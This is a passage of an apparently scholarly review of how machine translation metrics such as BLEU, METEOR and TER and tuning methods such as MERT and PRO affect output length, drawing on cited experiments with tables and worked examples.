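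Deletion is easier to justify when grammar constrains it. *Syntactic Models for Structural Word Insertion and Deletion* (Menezes and Quirk, 2008) describes a system that deletes words only in grammatical patterns learned from existing translations. From English to Japanese, which has no articles and often drops pronouns, "the" made up 59% of the deleted words, and most of the rest were punctuation, "a" and pronouns. The system deleted fewer than one word for every three sentences, and adding deletion alone raised BLEU by only 0.1. From English to Spanish, it deleted just 53 words in 5,000 sentences, mostly quotation marks that should usually have been kept. Chiang and colleagues' examples involve different languages, but a system that deletes one word in thirteen is probably removing more than the words that the target language's grammar makes unnecessary.

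Zhao and colleagues tested BLEU's tolerance of missing text more directly. They deleted 10% of the words from one of the four human references, cutting some sentences down to two or three words, and scored the result as if it were a system's output. With the shortest reference as the reference length, BLEU stayed at a perfect 1.0. It also stayed at 1.0 when they instead deleted 10% of the sentences. With the closest reference length, the score fell to 0.90 for the deleted words and 0.89 for the deleted sentences.

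The difference comes from surplus length. A human translation is usually longer than the shortest of four references, so it has words to spare under the shortest-length rule. Under the closest-length rule, a sentence copied from a reference is exactly as long as required, so every cut is penalized. Chiang and colleagues used the shortest-length rule throughout, which may partly explain their sentence-deletion result. A real system can still build up a surplus under the closest-length rule by producing sentences longer than any reference.

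### The strict brevity penalty

Chiang and colleagues' remedy, the strict brevity penalty, caps each sentence's length at that of its reference, as in the earlier two-sentence example. If c_i is the number of words in output sentence i and r_i is its reference length, the formula is:

BP = exp(1 − 1/x), where x = Σ min(c_i, r_i) / Σ r_i

The rest of BLEU stays the same.

In the sign-test case, the two systems scored 28.0 and 27.8 with the strict penalty, and the contradiction disappeared because the test no longer found a significant difference in either direction. Zhao and colleagues got the same result with their pair, which is a little odd because the gap between those two systems had doubled, from 0.8 to 1.6 points. The strict penalty removed the contradiction without making the test any better at showing which system was better.

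In the mixed-genre experiment, Chiang and colleagues retuned all the systems to strict BLEU. The genre-specific systems then led by 0.3 points on newswire, 0.4 on weblogs and 0.2 on the combined set, so the combined result was consistent with the result on each genre.

The deletion systems give the clearest evidence that the old penalty had influenced tuning:

| Deletion allowed | Tuned to BLEU: words deleted | Strict BLEU | Tuned to strict BLEU: words deleted | Strict BLEU |
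|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9 | 0 | 37.1 |
| Single words | 7.7% | 37.1 | 5.0% | 37.3 |
| Whole sentences only | 8.6% | 34.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

On the test set, changing the objective eliminated sentence deletion and reduced word deletion by about a third. The advantage of word deletion shrank from 0.8 points to an insignificant 0.2. The remaining 5% may include many deletions that a translator would approve of, but nobody checked.

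Strict BLEU still pools matches and totals over the whole test set before dividing, and Chiang and colleagues point out that no metric built this way can be fully decomposable. Extra words in an easy genre no longer relax the brevity penalty, but they still increase that genre's share of the pooled n-grams.

The strict penalty also removes some of the freedom in sentence length that BLEU's designers wanted to allow. If half the sentences are 10% too long and half are 10% too short, the ordinary penalty is 1 and the strict one is 0.949. A system that can only lengthen or shorten all its sentences together might write too much, because an extra word still helps in every sentence that is too short.

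Chiang and colleagues checked strict BLEU against human judgements from a 2007 evaluation of translation into English from German, Spanish and French. They ranked the systems by each metric and correlated the rankings with four kinds of human rating. Strict BLEU correlated better than ordinary BLEU with all four, averaging 71.9% against 67.1%. This is mildly encouraging, but it comes from the same small dataset in which rewarding junk words improved another metric's correlation. Word error rate is also decomposable, but its average correlation was only 48.0%, so decomposability alone does not make a metric good.

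### What readers lose

None of the three cases included human judges. Chiang and colleagues say that only human evaluation could settle whether BLEU rewards deletion fairly. Zhao and colleagues did collect human ratings, but on a very small scale. They had noticed that the statistical system with the highest BLEU score for Chinese-English news also lost the most under the strict penalty, nearly two points. Its output had 21,524 words, while the four references had between 25,222 and 27,731. A rule-based system that wrote 29,871 words lost only 0.1 points.

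They had five systems' translations of 20 test-set sentences rated from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency. Two were combination systems, which merge the output of several other systems. The BLEU scores below, multiplied by 100, are for the whole test set.

| System | BLEU | Strict BLEU | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination A | 29.4 | 27.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Top statistical system | 28.1 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
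| Combination B | 26.8 | 25.6 | 3.6 | 3.45 |
| Rule-based system | 22.8 | 21.9 | 3.7 | 3.45 |
| Another statistical system | 22.6 | 21.2 | 3.25 | 3.2 |

The two systems with the highest BLEU scores had the lowest adequacy. Combination A mostly repeated sentences from the top statistical system. One source sentence described a portrait in a woman's home that had been edited on a computer to remove everyone except two leaders. Combination A translated this as "Zhang Xiuhua, a computer processing, and other personnel have been only two people."

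Twenty sentences are too few to rank systems, and Zhao and colleagues picked three of the five systems because their scores already looked strange. The table also isn't clear evidence of length gaming. Using the closest reference length instead of the shortest lowered the top statistical system's BLEU score by about 5%, so its short output may well have lowered its score. The strict penalty ranked all five systems in the same order as ordinary BLEU, so it didn't resolve the disagreement with the judges.

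BLEU gives a missing verb the same weight as a missing comma. Research on cross-lingual question answering, where someone asks a question in English and gets translated sentences as answers, gives a better idea of how much missing words matter. *MT Error Detection for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Parton and McKeown, 2010) cites an analysis of a Chinese-English system in which missing content words made up 22% of all errors. It also cites a study in which two systems dropped the verb in 4% to 7% of translations, and restoring it made 7% of the sentences more relevant to the question.

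Neither study traced the missing words to tuning. Still, Parton and McKeown's experiment suggests that a higher BLEU score doesn't guarantee that those words will be translated. They flagged likely errors in Arabic-English output, including deleted content words, and retranslated those sentences with a slower system that scored 4 BLEU points higher on a standard test. Readers thought its translations were clearly better, but it corrected the flagged errors only 39% of the time and made almost no difference to how relevant the answers were.

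## Tuning experiments scored by several metrics

Between 2009 and 2017, several researchers tuned the same translation system in different ways and measured how long its output became. Some changed the metric in the objective, while others kept BLEU and changed the tuning method.

Output can be the wrong length for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The metric may give its best scores to output that is too long or too short, in which case a better search would make the problem worse. Or the metric may favour the right length but the tuning method may fail to find it, in which case the method needs to be fixed.

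### Tuning to BLEU, METEOR and TER

He and Way tuned every system with MERT and varied the metric. They used Moses, a freely available phrase-based translator. MERT searched lists of 100 candidates per sentence from 20 starting points. For English-French and French-English, they tuned on 1,000 sentences and tested on another 1,000, with one reference each. For Chinese-English, they tested on a 2006 NIST set with several references. They scored each system by all three metrics. The scores below are multiplied by 100, and length is a percentage of the average reference length.

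| Task | Tuned to | BLEU | METEOR | TER | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-French | BLEU | 24.3 | 17.6 | 62.0 | 99% |
| | METEOR | 25.1 | 18.3 | 60.3 | 96% |
| | TER | 23.9 | 17.8 | 59.2 | 89% |
| French-English | BLEU | 32.8 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 100% |
| | METEOR | 31.4 | 56.4 | 55.5 | 109% |
| | TER | 29.5 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 93% |
| Chinese-English | BLEU | 20.1 | 45.5 | 69.6 | 102% |
| | METEOR | 17.7 | 46.4 | 82.0 | 121% |
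| | TER | 18.5 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 77% |

Tuning to BLEU kept the output within 2% of the reference length. Tuning to TER always gave the shortest output, which was missing almost a quarter of the expected words in translations from Chinese.

In two of the tasks, the short output had a much better TER. In French-to-English translation, however, the TER-tuned system's output had 7% fewer words than the BLEU-tuned system's and scored 3.3 BLEU points lower, with no improvement in TER. Even on the tuning set, its TER was better by less than 0.1 points. This is consistent with how TER is calculated, since outputs of quite different lengths can have nearly the same score.

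The 89% length for English-French overstates TER's effect, because the test set also lowered it. The three systems' lengths were 104%, 105% and 96% on the tuning set, and all three fell by at least five percentage points on the test set. A fairer measure is the gap between TER and BLEU tuning, which was 8 points on the tuning set and 10 on the test set.

In the table, tuning to METEOR from English to French produced a higher BLEU score than tuning to BLEU, which has no obvious connection to length. He and Way suggest that METEOR is more reliable when there is only one reference. But the METEOR-tuned system also had the higher BLEU score on the tuning set, so when MERT was tuning to BLEU, it must have missed better weights. He and Way report one result per objective, and MERT's results vary between runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

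They also give an example of the systems' styles. The reference, 21 tokens long with punctuation, is about making safe products without going "over the top with extreme actions". The METEOR-tuned system used 27 tokens and ended with "as a combination of extreme actions". The TER-tuned system used 20 and ended with "certain limits extreme through actions". The TER-tuned output is closer to the reference's length but harder to read.

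### METEOR's preference for long output

METEOR made the output too long in both tasks with English as the target language. Lavie and Denkowski (2009), in *The METEOR metric for automatic evaluation of machine translation*, define the score as a weighted average of precision and recall, reduced by a penalty for broken-up matches. Their formula rearranges to:

METEOR = (1 − penalty) × m / (α × r + (1 − α) × t)

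penalty = γ × (runs / m)^β

Here m is the number of matched words, r is the number of reference words and t is the number of output words. A run, which He and Way call a chunk, is a stretch of matched words that is unbroken and in the same order in both sentences. The developers chose α, β and γ separately for each language to agree as well as possible with human ratings.

For English, α is 0.81, so each reference word adds 0.81 to the denominator and each output word adds only 0.19. Surplus words therefore lower the score only slightly. French has a similar α of 0.76, but its γ, the largest possible penalty, is 1.0, compared with 0.28 for English.

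Suppose the reference and the output each have 20 words, and 12 words match in five contiguous runs. The table gives the METEOR score after adding one word, first with the English settings and then with γ raised to 1.0.

| Added word | γ = 0.28 | γ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | 0.310 |
| Matches nothing | 0.514 | 0.307 |
| Matches, but stands alone | 0.549 | 0.305 |
| Matches and extends a run | 0.562 | 0.353 |

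With the English settings, an isolated correct word raises the score by 0.030 and a useless one lowers it by 0.005. Adding a doubtful word that would be isolated therefore raises the expected score if the word has more than about a one-in-seven chance of being right. With γ at 1.0, an isolated correct word lowers the score, and only words that extend a run of correct words raise it.

He and Way repaired METEOR by setting γ to 1.0 for every language. From French to English, this cut the surplus length from 9% to 3% and raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.9, slightly above the score from tuning to BLEU itself. From Chinese, the surplus fell only from 21% to 13%. The system tuned to the repaired version scored 46.5 on the original METEOR, against 46.4 for the system tuned to the original, so the extra eight percentage points of length did not improve the score even on the metric that had led to them.

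In *Meteor 1.3*, Denkowski and Lavie (2011) later tuned an Urdu-English system to four versions of METEOR, three times each, using one reference translation. The table shows average scores on news text. For comparison, tuning to BLEU gave a BLEU score of 23.7 and a TER of 72.5.

| METEOR version | α | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to human rankings | 0.85 | 19.3 | 94.6 |
| Fitted to adequacy ratings | 0.75 | 22.9 | 77.3 |
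| Balanced for tuning | 0.50 | 24.9 | 69.5 |
| Fitted to HTER | 0.40 | 25.2 | 66.7 |

The more a version favoured recall, the worse its system scored on the other two metrics. A TER of 94.6 is very poor, since a system that wrote nothing would score 100 against a single reference. Denkowski and Lavie don't report output lengths, and the versions differ in other settings too, so the table doesn't prove that surplus words caused the worse scores. However, they say that biased metrics, such as those that favour recall over precision, lead MERT to "pathological translations".

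The version of the metric fitted to human rankings gave the worst results when used for tuning. Denkowski and Lavie explain that developers design metrics to compare finished translations, mostly from systems tuned to BLEU. These systems produce roughly the right number of words, so a metric can favour recall heavily without being tested on translations padded with guessed words.

### Several references or a weaker system

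He and Way conclude that using several references amplifies the biases of TER and METEOR, because the most extreme lengths, 77% and 121%, came from the Chinese-English task. TER's bias may grow partly because it uses the average reference length. METEOR's may grow because it scores the output against each reference separately and keeps the best result, which gives a wordy translation several chances to cover one of them well.

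However, the Chinese-English task also had a different source language and different training data, and its system was much weaker. Its TER after BLEU tuning was 69.6, even though having several references should have lowered it. A weak system has more doubtful words, which TER often rewards omitting and METEOR rewards including. Both biases could therefore be larger in a weak system, even with only one reference.

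The Urdu-English results also suggest this, since tuning on METEOR did the most harm there, with a single tuning reference. Separating the two explanations would require tuning one system twice on the same sentences, first with one reference and then with four, which He and Way did not do.

### Pairwise ranking optimization

The other group of experiments kept BLEU as the goal and changed the tuning method. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, introduced pairwise ranking optimization, or PRO, because MERT cannot handle more than a couple of dozen features. PRO runs in the same loop as MERT but chooses the weights differently in each round:

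1. For each sentence, draw 5,000 random pairs of candidates and score every candidate with BLEU+1.
2. Discard pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.05, and keep the 50 pairs with the largest differences.
3. In each pair, subtract the worse candidate's feature values from the better candidate's.
4. Train a classifier to find weights that make the weighted sum of these differences positive for as many pairs as possible.

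In Hopkins and May's example, the French sentence "il ne va pas" has two candidate translations: "he goes not", with feature values 2 and 4, and "she not go", with values 6 and 1. The first has the better score, so a correct ranking must place it above the second. Subtracting the second candidate's values from the first's gives −4 and 3. With weights of −2 and 1, the weighted sum of these differences is 8 + 3 = 11, which is positive, so the weights rank the pair correctly.

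Hopkins and May found that PRO matched MERT's BLEU scores on three language pairs and could also tune systems with more than 6,000 features. But they ranked candidates with BLEU+1 and evaluated the finished system with ordinary BLEU, so PRO optimizes a slightly different score from the one its users report.

### Short output from PRO

Users of PRO noticed that its translations were too short, and some ran a few rounds of MERT afterwards to correct the length. Nakov and colleagues investigated the cause in 2012 with Arabic-English systems. They used NIST data with four references and transcripts of TED talks with one reference. The TED tuning and test sets differed slightly in length, so they also ran experiments with the two sets swapped. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

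Their most informative test swapped the objectives of two tuning methods, PRO and MIRA. MIRA, the margin-infused relaxed algorithm, updates the weights after each sentence. However, it scores each candidate together with running totals from other sentences, which approximates BLEU for a whole test set. Nakov and colleagues gave PRO a similar objective and gave MIRA the sentence-level BLEU+1. The table shows length ratios on the tuning sets.

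| Method | Objective | NIST | TED | TED swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | Sentence BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO | Whole-set BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA | Sentence BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA | Whole-set BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT | Whole-set BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

MIRA also produced short output when it used the same objective as PRO, but the problem was less severe, so something in PRO's own procedure probably contributed too. On all three tuning sets, PRO's output had a higher average sentence-level BLEU than MERT's, so PRO had not simply failed at its task.

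Nakov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the smoothing in BLEU+1. Their version adds one to the matches and totals for all four n-gram lengths, including single words. This raises the precisions but does not change the brevity penalty. The increase causes harm because it is larger for shorter output. A uniform increase would be harmless, since BLEU multiplies the combined precisions by the brevity penalty.

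To see the size of the effect, suppose the reference has 20 words and the output's 1-grams, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams match it at rates of 60%, 35%, 20% and 10%, regardless of the output's length. The figures are invented, and the match counts are averages.

| Output words | Smoothed precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU+1 | Change from 20 words | Change in plain BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.307 | 0.949 | 0.291 | −4.3% | −5.1% |
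| 20 | 0.305 | 1 | 0.305 | | |
| 21 | 0.302 | 1 | 0.302 | −0.8% | 0 |

Smoothing reduces the penalty for a missing word and makes an extra word of average quality slightly harmful to the score. The best length in this example is still 20 words, so this small bias would shorten the output only if the system were also uncertain about particular words.

### Repairs to PRO

Nakov and colleagues also changed PRO one part at a time. The table gives the length ratio on the tuning set, followed by the change in BLEU on the test set.

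| Change | NIST | TED | TED swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Choose pairs at random, with no minimum difference | 0.981 (−0.22) | 0.967 (−0.05) | 0.954 (−0.09) |
| Remove the smoothing | 0.987 (+0.13) | 0.970 (+0.12) | 0.953 (+0.04) |
| Add one to the reference length too | 0.988 (+0.20) | 0.987 (+0.04) | 0.991 (+0.65) |
| Adjust reference lengths for the previous round's error | 0.984 (+0.05) | 0.975 (+0.05) | 0.972 (+0.30) |
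| Turn the brevity penalty into a bonus for long sentences | 0.992 (+0.36) | 1.024 (−0.71) | 1.033 (−0.05) |

How PRO selects pairs made little difference, except on one TED set. Adding one to the reference length gave the largest gain, 0.65 BLEU points. Nakov and colleagues justify this as consistent smoothing, since an extra matching n-gram implies a longer reference.

The row without smoothing casts some doubt on that explanation. If smoothing were the main cause, removing it should have restored the length, but doing so closed at most about a third of the gap, and almost none of it on the swapped TED data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because plain BLEU gives many candidates a score of zero, which leaves PRO with fewer useful pairs. Still, adding one to the reference length may work partly by offsetting the short output rather than correcting its cause, since it moves the best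 length in the 20-word example to 21.

Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, give another reason not to attribute too much of the short output to smoothing. They tuned Chinese-English and Arabic-English systems with seven kinds of smoothing and with none, using a method that maximizes the expected sum of sentence scores rather than PRO. With a small set of features, no two versions differed significantly in test BLEU. They did not report lengths, so all eight versions might have been equally short. Scoring sentences separately is a better-supported cause of short output, because replacing it restored the length on every tuning set in Nakov and colleagues' experiments.

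An output length closer to the reference didn't guarantee a higher BLEU score either. On the original TED split, unrepaired PRO scored 26.3 on the test set with a length ratio of 0.965, while MERT scored 25.8 with a ratio of 1.017. Nakov and colleagues couldn't recommend one repair for all data. They advised developers to try several and keep the one whose output was closest to the reference length on the tuning set.

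### Runaway length

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, tuned on the longest half of the NIST sentences, which should help if smoothing matters most in short sentences. PRO's test score was 44.6, about three points below the scores from MERT and MIRA on the same sentences.

They found the reason in the pairs that PRO was learning from. In the first round, the better candidates averaged 45.2 words and the worse ones 44.6. PRO learned that longer was better and overshot, so the worse candidates averaged 70.5 words in the second round and 261 in the third. One of these "monsters", for a 23-word reference about strength in unity, had more than a hundred words and mentioned Pearl Harbor, tourism income and an athletics federation.

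PRO could not recover because it keeps the candidates from earlier rounds and tends to select pairs with the largest difference in score. Once the lists contained monsters, nearly every pair it selected compared a reasonable translation with a monster. Such pairs provide no information about how to distinguish a good translation from a slightly better one.

The tuning method was at fault here. MIRA still scored 47.6 when the researchers gave it BLEU+1, while PRO fell to 21.4 with MIRA's objective. The 2012 length fix raised PRO only to 45.7 and didn't remove the monsters. Rejecting any pair whose lengths differed by more than five words removed them and raised the score to 48.1. With the full tuning set, ordinary PRO scored 47.8 and the length limit wasn't needed.

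### What the tuning set teaches

A method that gets the length right on its tuning set can still get it wrong on new text. *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel, 2015) examined this for MERT and PRO. It defined a tuning set's verbosity as the number of reference words per source word, and split Arabic-English and Spanish-English sets into subsets of short, medium and long sentences.

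The verbosity of MERT's output on the tuning set had a correlation of 0.98 with the verbosity of the references. On new text, the correlation was still between 0.95 and 0.98. In effect, MERT learns a fixed number of output words per source word, much like the uniform rate that Chiang and colleagues found in their mixed-genre system. If the new references are wordier than the tuning references, the output will be too short.

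PRO's output length correlated less strongly with verbosity (0.44) and also depended on the length of the source sentences. Its translations were slightly too short after tuning on short sentences and too long after tuning on long ones. This fits the smoothing explanation, because adding one to a count matters more when the count is small.

Guzmán and colleagues also repeated the Arabic-English experiments with one reference instead of several. For both methods, using several references brought the length ratio closer to 1, which they attribute to BLEU's closest-length rule. More references therefore don't increase length errors in general, regardless of their effect on TER and METEOR.

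The choice of tuning sentences had a large effect on BLEU. When Guzmán and colleagues tuned PRO on the half of each Arabic-English set with the lowest verbosity, the average test score with several references was 47.6, compared with 50.8 when they used the half with the highest verbosity. They warn that a lucky choice of tuning data can overshadow real advances in translation.

### How much of a BLEU gain is length

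When Hopkins and May added hundreds or thousands of features, PRO's test scores changed by between −0.1 and +1.3 BLEU points, with an average gain of 0.6. The repairs to PRO's length produced gains of a similar size, though on different data.

Dividing a BLEU score by the brevity penalty for its length ratio gives the mean precision. The table lists this precision for the best repairs of 2012 and for PRO tuned on only the longest half of its sentences, with a safeguard against monsters. The precisions are approximate because the published figures are averages of three runs.

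| Change to PRO | Length ratio | BLEU | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, TED swapped | 0.945 to 0.982 | 26.5 to 27.1 | 28.0 to 27.6 |
| Repair, NIST | 0.976 to 0.991 | 48.5 to 48.8 | 49.7 to 49.3 |
| Longest half, one reference | 0.934 to 0.969 | 28.9 to 29.5 | 31.0 to 30.5 |
| Longest half, four references | 0.972 to 0.980 | 47.2 to 47.5 | 48.6 to 48.4 |

In every row, precision fell, but the brevity penalty shrank enough to raise BLEU anyway. If the first repair had only added words, its figures would mean that the new words matched about 60% as often as the old ones. Adding words that match at that rate raises BLEU only while the output is shorter than the reference.

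Nakov and Vogel (2017), in *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, examined the weights behind the last two rows. Tuning on longer sentences reduced the penalty for extra words, as expected, but it also allowed more reordering and made the systems rely slightly more on word-by-word translation probabilities. Some sentences may therefore have improved for reasons other than length.

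BLEU does not measure whether readers would prefer the longer versions. A word that matches no reference may be padding or a correct translation in different wording. Guzmán and colleagues point out that verbosity is often a translator's stylistic choice and is not necessarily related to fluency or adequacy.

Scoring the output with more metrics doesn't show which system is best, because each metric tends to reward a different output length. In He and Way's Chinese-English experiment, the systems tuned to BLEU, METEOR and TER each scored best on the metric used to tune them, although their output ranged from 77% to 121% of the reference length. Choosing among them takes human judges, and Chen and Cherry cite a 2010 study by Cer, Manning and Jurafsky as evidence that judges favour systems tuned to BLEU.

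## Experiments that control output length directly

In the tuning experiments, output length changed as a side effect of the metric or the tuning method. Other researchers controlled length directly. Practitioners sometimes claim that such controls, especially target-length features, raise BLEU without improving translations.

### Kinds of length control

The simplest way to control output length is the word penalty, and tuning to BLEU usually sets it well. Devlin (2009), in *Lexical Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, describes a system built at the US research company BBN. He reports that tuning generally brings the output to about 100% of the reference length, though the length may swing from 105% to 95% in early rounds.

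A word penalty changes a translation's score by the same amount for every word, however many words the sentence needs. Zens and Ney (2006), in *N-Gram Posterior Probabilities for Statistical Machine Translation*, added a feature that favors some lengths over others for each source sentence. Their system at RWTH Aachen University listed the 10,000 best candidate translations of the sentence, added up the probabilities of all candidates with the same number of words, and used the logarithm of that total as the feature.

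In a made-up example, the top candidate has 11 words and a probability of 0.30. Three candidates have 12 words, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, and one has 13 words and a probability of 0.15. The total probability is 0.55 for length 12 and 0.30 for length 11, so the most probable 12-word candidate wins if the new feature has a weight above 0.3.

Another kind of feature divides the number of output words by the number of source words. All candidates for a sentence share the same source, so this ratio ranks them exactly as a word count would. But one extra word adds 0.1 to the ratio for a 10-word source sentence and only 0.025 for a 40-word one, so the same weight controls length more tightly for short sentences.

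Developers can also include a target length in the tuning objective and penalize output that misses it. In neural systems, they usually adjust the score of each finished translation, either by dividing it by the number of words or by adding a reward for each word.

### Evidence for the practitioners' claim

A first-hand statement of the claim is hard to find. The papers from BBN, RWTH Aachen and the Universitat Politècnica de València that tested length features between 2006 and 2012 do not make it, and none of them had human judges compare translations with and without the feature. Chiang and colleagues came closest to making the claim in 2008, when they concluded that part of their gain from deleting words was probably an artifact, but they had no human ratings.

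The claim therefore rests mostly on BLEU's arithmetic and on indirect evidence, such as the repairs to PRO that raised BLEU while precision fell. The arithmetic makes the claim plausible. Devlin writes that researchers generally treat a gain of 0.5 BLEU points as the smallest worth publishing. A system that scores 50 with output 3% too short can gain about that much by lengthening its output by one percentage point, if precision stays the same.

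Adding a length feature to Zens and Ney's system raised BLEU by 0.3 points on the tuning set and by 0.5 to 0.8 points on three new test sets. At their scores of around 30, length alone could explain the test-set gains if the output had been too short and the feature lengthened it by roughly 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. They do not report lengths, so this remains possible. The NIST score also rose, but it cannot rule out a length effect because it too combines n-gram precision with a brevity penalty.

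The three printed examples come from the complete system, which also had other new features. In all three, the new translation is longer than the old one. In one, "no organization claimed the attack" became "no organization claimed responsibility for the attack", which is plainly better. Researchers choose which examples to print, so three are weak evidence, but they show that longer output can raise BLEU for a good reason.

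In *Explicit Length Modelling for Statistical Machine Translation*, Silvestre-Cerdà, Andrés-Ferrer and Civera (2012) used features that estimated how likely a phrase of one length is to translate a phrase of another. A reviewer objected that they had reported only final BLEU scores and not the brevity penalties. The researchers checked and found that the penalties were very similar with and without the new features. They attributed the small gains to a better choice of phrases, and said that any better prediction of sentence length would be a side effect.

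In *Effective Use of Linguistic and Contextual Information for Statistical Machine Translation*, Shen, Xu and colleagues at BBN (2009) tuned to BLEU but also reported TER, to detect gains that were "artificial, i.e., specific to the tuning metric". Their length feature modelled how many source words usually fill each gap in a translation rule. English prefers "the boy's mother" when the phrase for the owner is short, but "the mother of the boy who is sick" when it is long. On four test sets, the feature raised BLEU by 0.2 to 0.7 points and lowered TER by 0.3 to 0.7.

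The agreement between BLEU and TER is decent evidence against padding, because words that match nothing can never lower TER. But after the system reranked its candidates with a larger language model, the feature still raised BLEU by 0.3 points on one Chinese-English set without improving TER.

These two studies are also weak tests of the claim because their features do not directly set the number of output words. Researchers use the term "length feature" for several quite different things, and a result for one may not apply to another.

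### A length target in the objective

Devlin and Matsoukas (2012), in *Trait-Based Hypothesis Selection For Machine Translation*, controlled total length much more directly. They wanted a single BBN system to produce several different translations of the same text, which another program could then merge into a better one. One way to get a different translation is to ask for the best output that is 5% shorter than usual. The difficulty is deciding which 5% of the words to drop, and they left that to the tuning program by changing its objective:

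objective = expected BLEU − 10 × (L − 0.95 × L0)²

Here L is the number of output words per source word over the whole tuning set, and L0 is its usual value. Expected BLEU is a smooth version of BLEU that covers all the listed candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If L0 is 1.2, the target is 1.14. The penalty for leaving the output at its usual length would be 10 × 0.06², or 0.036, which is 3.6 points on the 100-point BLEU scale. The penalty for missing the target by 0.01 is only 0.1 points, so the output ends up very close to the target.

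Output length was one of seven "traits" that Devlin and Matsoukas varied. Others included the share of source content words left untranslated, the amount of reordering and the average number of target words per translation rule. For each trait, they searched for the highest and lowest values that lowered BLEU by no more than 0.5 points, then repeated the search with a limit of 2 points. This gave 28 variants to merge.

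Before making the variants, they added the seven traits to the system as ordinary features and tuned it to BLEU again, which raised BLEU by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The table shows their results on two Arabic-English test sets. The mean precisions are calculated from the published BLEU scores and length ratios.

| Test set | System | BLEU | Length ratio | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 newswire | Baseline | 55.11 | 0.991 | 55.6 |
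| | Seven traits added | 55.79 | 0.993 | 56.2 |
| | 28 variants merged in | 56.65 | 0.993 | 57.1 |
| 2008 | Baseline | 46.75 | 0.961 | 48.7 |
| | Seven traits added | 47.23 | 0.960 | 49.2 |
| | 28 variants merged in | 48.00 | 0.962 | 49.9 |

Length explains little of these gains. On the 2006 set, the change in the brevity penalty accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.7 points. On the 2008 set, the output became slightly shorter, so precision must account for the whole gain. Merging in the variants added another 0.8 points without much change in length, even though some of the variants were deliberately too long or too short.

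However, the experiment does not really test length features. The baseline already counted output words as a feature, as Devlin and Matsoukas point out in a footnote. The length trait added a second word count and a count of source words, which is the same for every candidate and cannot affect the choice between them. The other six traits were new, and the tuning program used at least one of them, increasing reordering by 7.5% on the 2008 set. The length trait probably contributed little to the gain of 0.5 to 0.7 points.

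The 2008 output was still about 4% too short. If it had matched the reference length without losing precision, the baseline would have scored nearly two points higher, a far larger gain than the traits gave. Tuning did not produce this gain, perhaps because the tuning references were less wordy than the test references.

Such features can therefore raise BLEU for reasons other than length. The results don't show whether readers would prefer the new translations. Devlin and Matsoukas tuned and tested with BLEU alone, so the higher precision could be partly specific to that metric.

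### Neural systems that stop too early

A length control can correct a serious fault in neural translation. A neural system produces its output one word or part of a word at a time and ends with a stop marker. It scores a translation by adding up the log-probabilities of these pieces. As in a statistical language model, this favours short output, so stopping early can score highest.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, illustrate length bias with the sentence "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", which their system split into 12 pieces. The empty translation, which is just the stop marker, had a log probability of −10.1. To beat it, the correct translation would need an average probability above about 0.46 across its 12 pieces and the stop marker. Its score fell below that of the empty translation by the third piece.

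The system often avoids this mistake because its search is narrow. At each step, beam search keeps only the best partial translations, up to a fixed number called the beam size. The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a beam of 10 discards it. A beam of 1,000 keeps it, and the system outputs it once the scores of the longer translations fall below its own, so a more thorough search can give a worse translation.

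Murray and Chiang compare three corrections. If s is the original score and m is the number of pieces, they are:

Length normalization: s / m

Google's version: s / ((5 + m) / 6)^α

Word reward: s + γ × m

Suppose one candidate has 10 pieces and a score of −8.0, and another has 14 pieces and a score of −10.5. Without correction, the shorter one wins. Length normalization changes the scores to −0.80 and −0.75, so the longer one wins. With a word reward, the longer one wins if γ is above 0.625. Google's milder version of length normalization still favours the shorter one when α is 1.

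The word reward works just like the word penalty in statistical systems, but Murray and Chiang tuned it to the length of the references instead of to BLEU. They translated about a thousand sentences, raised the reward γ if the output was too short or lowered it if the output was too long, and then translated again. The procedure does not depend on which words match, so it cannot select padding that happens to raise BLEU. It isn't entirely neutral, though, because it aims for the length at which BLEU's brevity penalty disappears.

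The table shows their Russian-English results. The mean precisions are again calculated from the published figures, and the one for the shortest output is very approximate.

| Correction | Beam size | BLEU | METEOR | Length ratio | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 0.90 | 27.8 |
| None | 150 | 22.5 | 28.8 | 0.81 | 28.4 |
| None | 1,000 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 0.31 | 34 |
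| Word reward | 10 | 26.5 | 32.0 | 0.98 | 27.0 |
| Word reward | 1,000 | 25.7 | 31.2 | 1.02 | 25.7 |
| Length normalization | 10 | 26.2 | 31.8 | 0.96 | 27.3 |
| Length normalization | 1,000 | 25.3 | 31.2 | 1.02 | 25.3 |

Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the uncorrected system's score by more than 20 BLEU points and left 37.3% of its translations empty. On sentences of up to ten words, the score fell by less than 2 points. The word reward restored both length and score, and length normalization worked nearly as well.

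However, precision fell each time. At a beam size of 10, the word reward raised BLEU by 1.6 points but lowered mean precision by about 0.8. The repairs to PRO showed the same pattern, which would look like length gaming if judged only by BLEU's components. Even at a beam size of 1,000, where the improvement is clear, the truncated output had higher precision. One likely reason is that most of the sentences still translated were short and easy.

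In the smaller systems for French and English, the benefit was less clear. These are the results with a beam size of 10:

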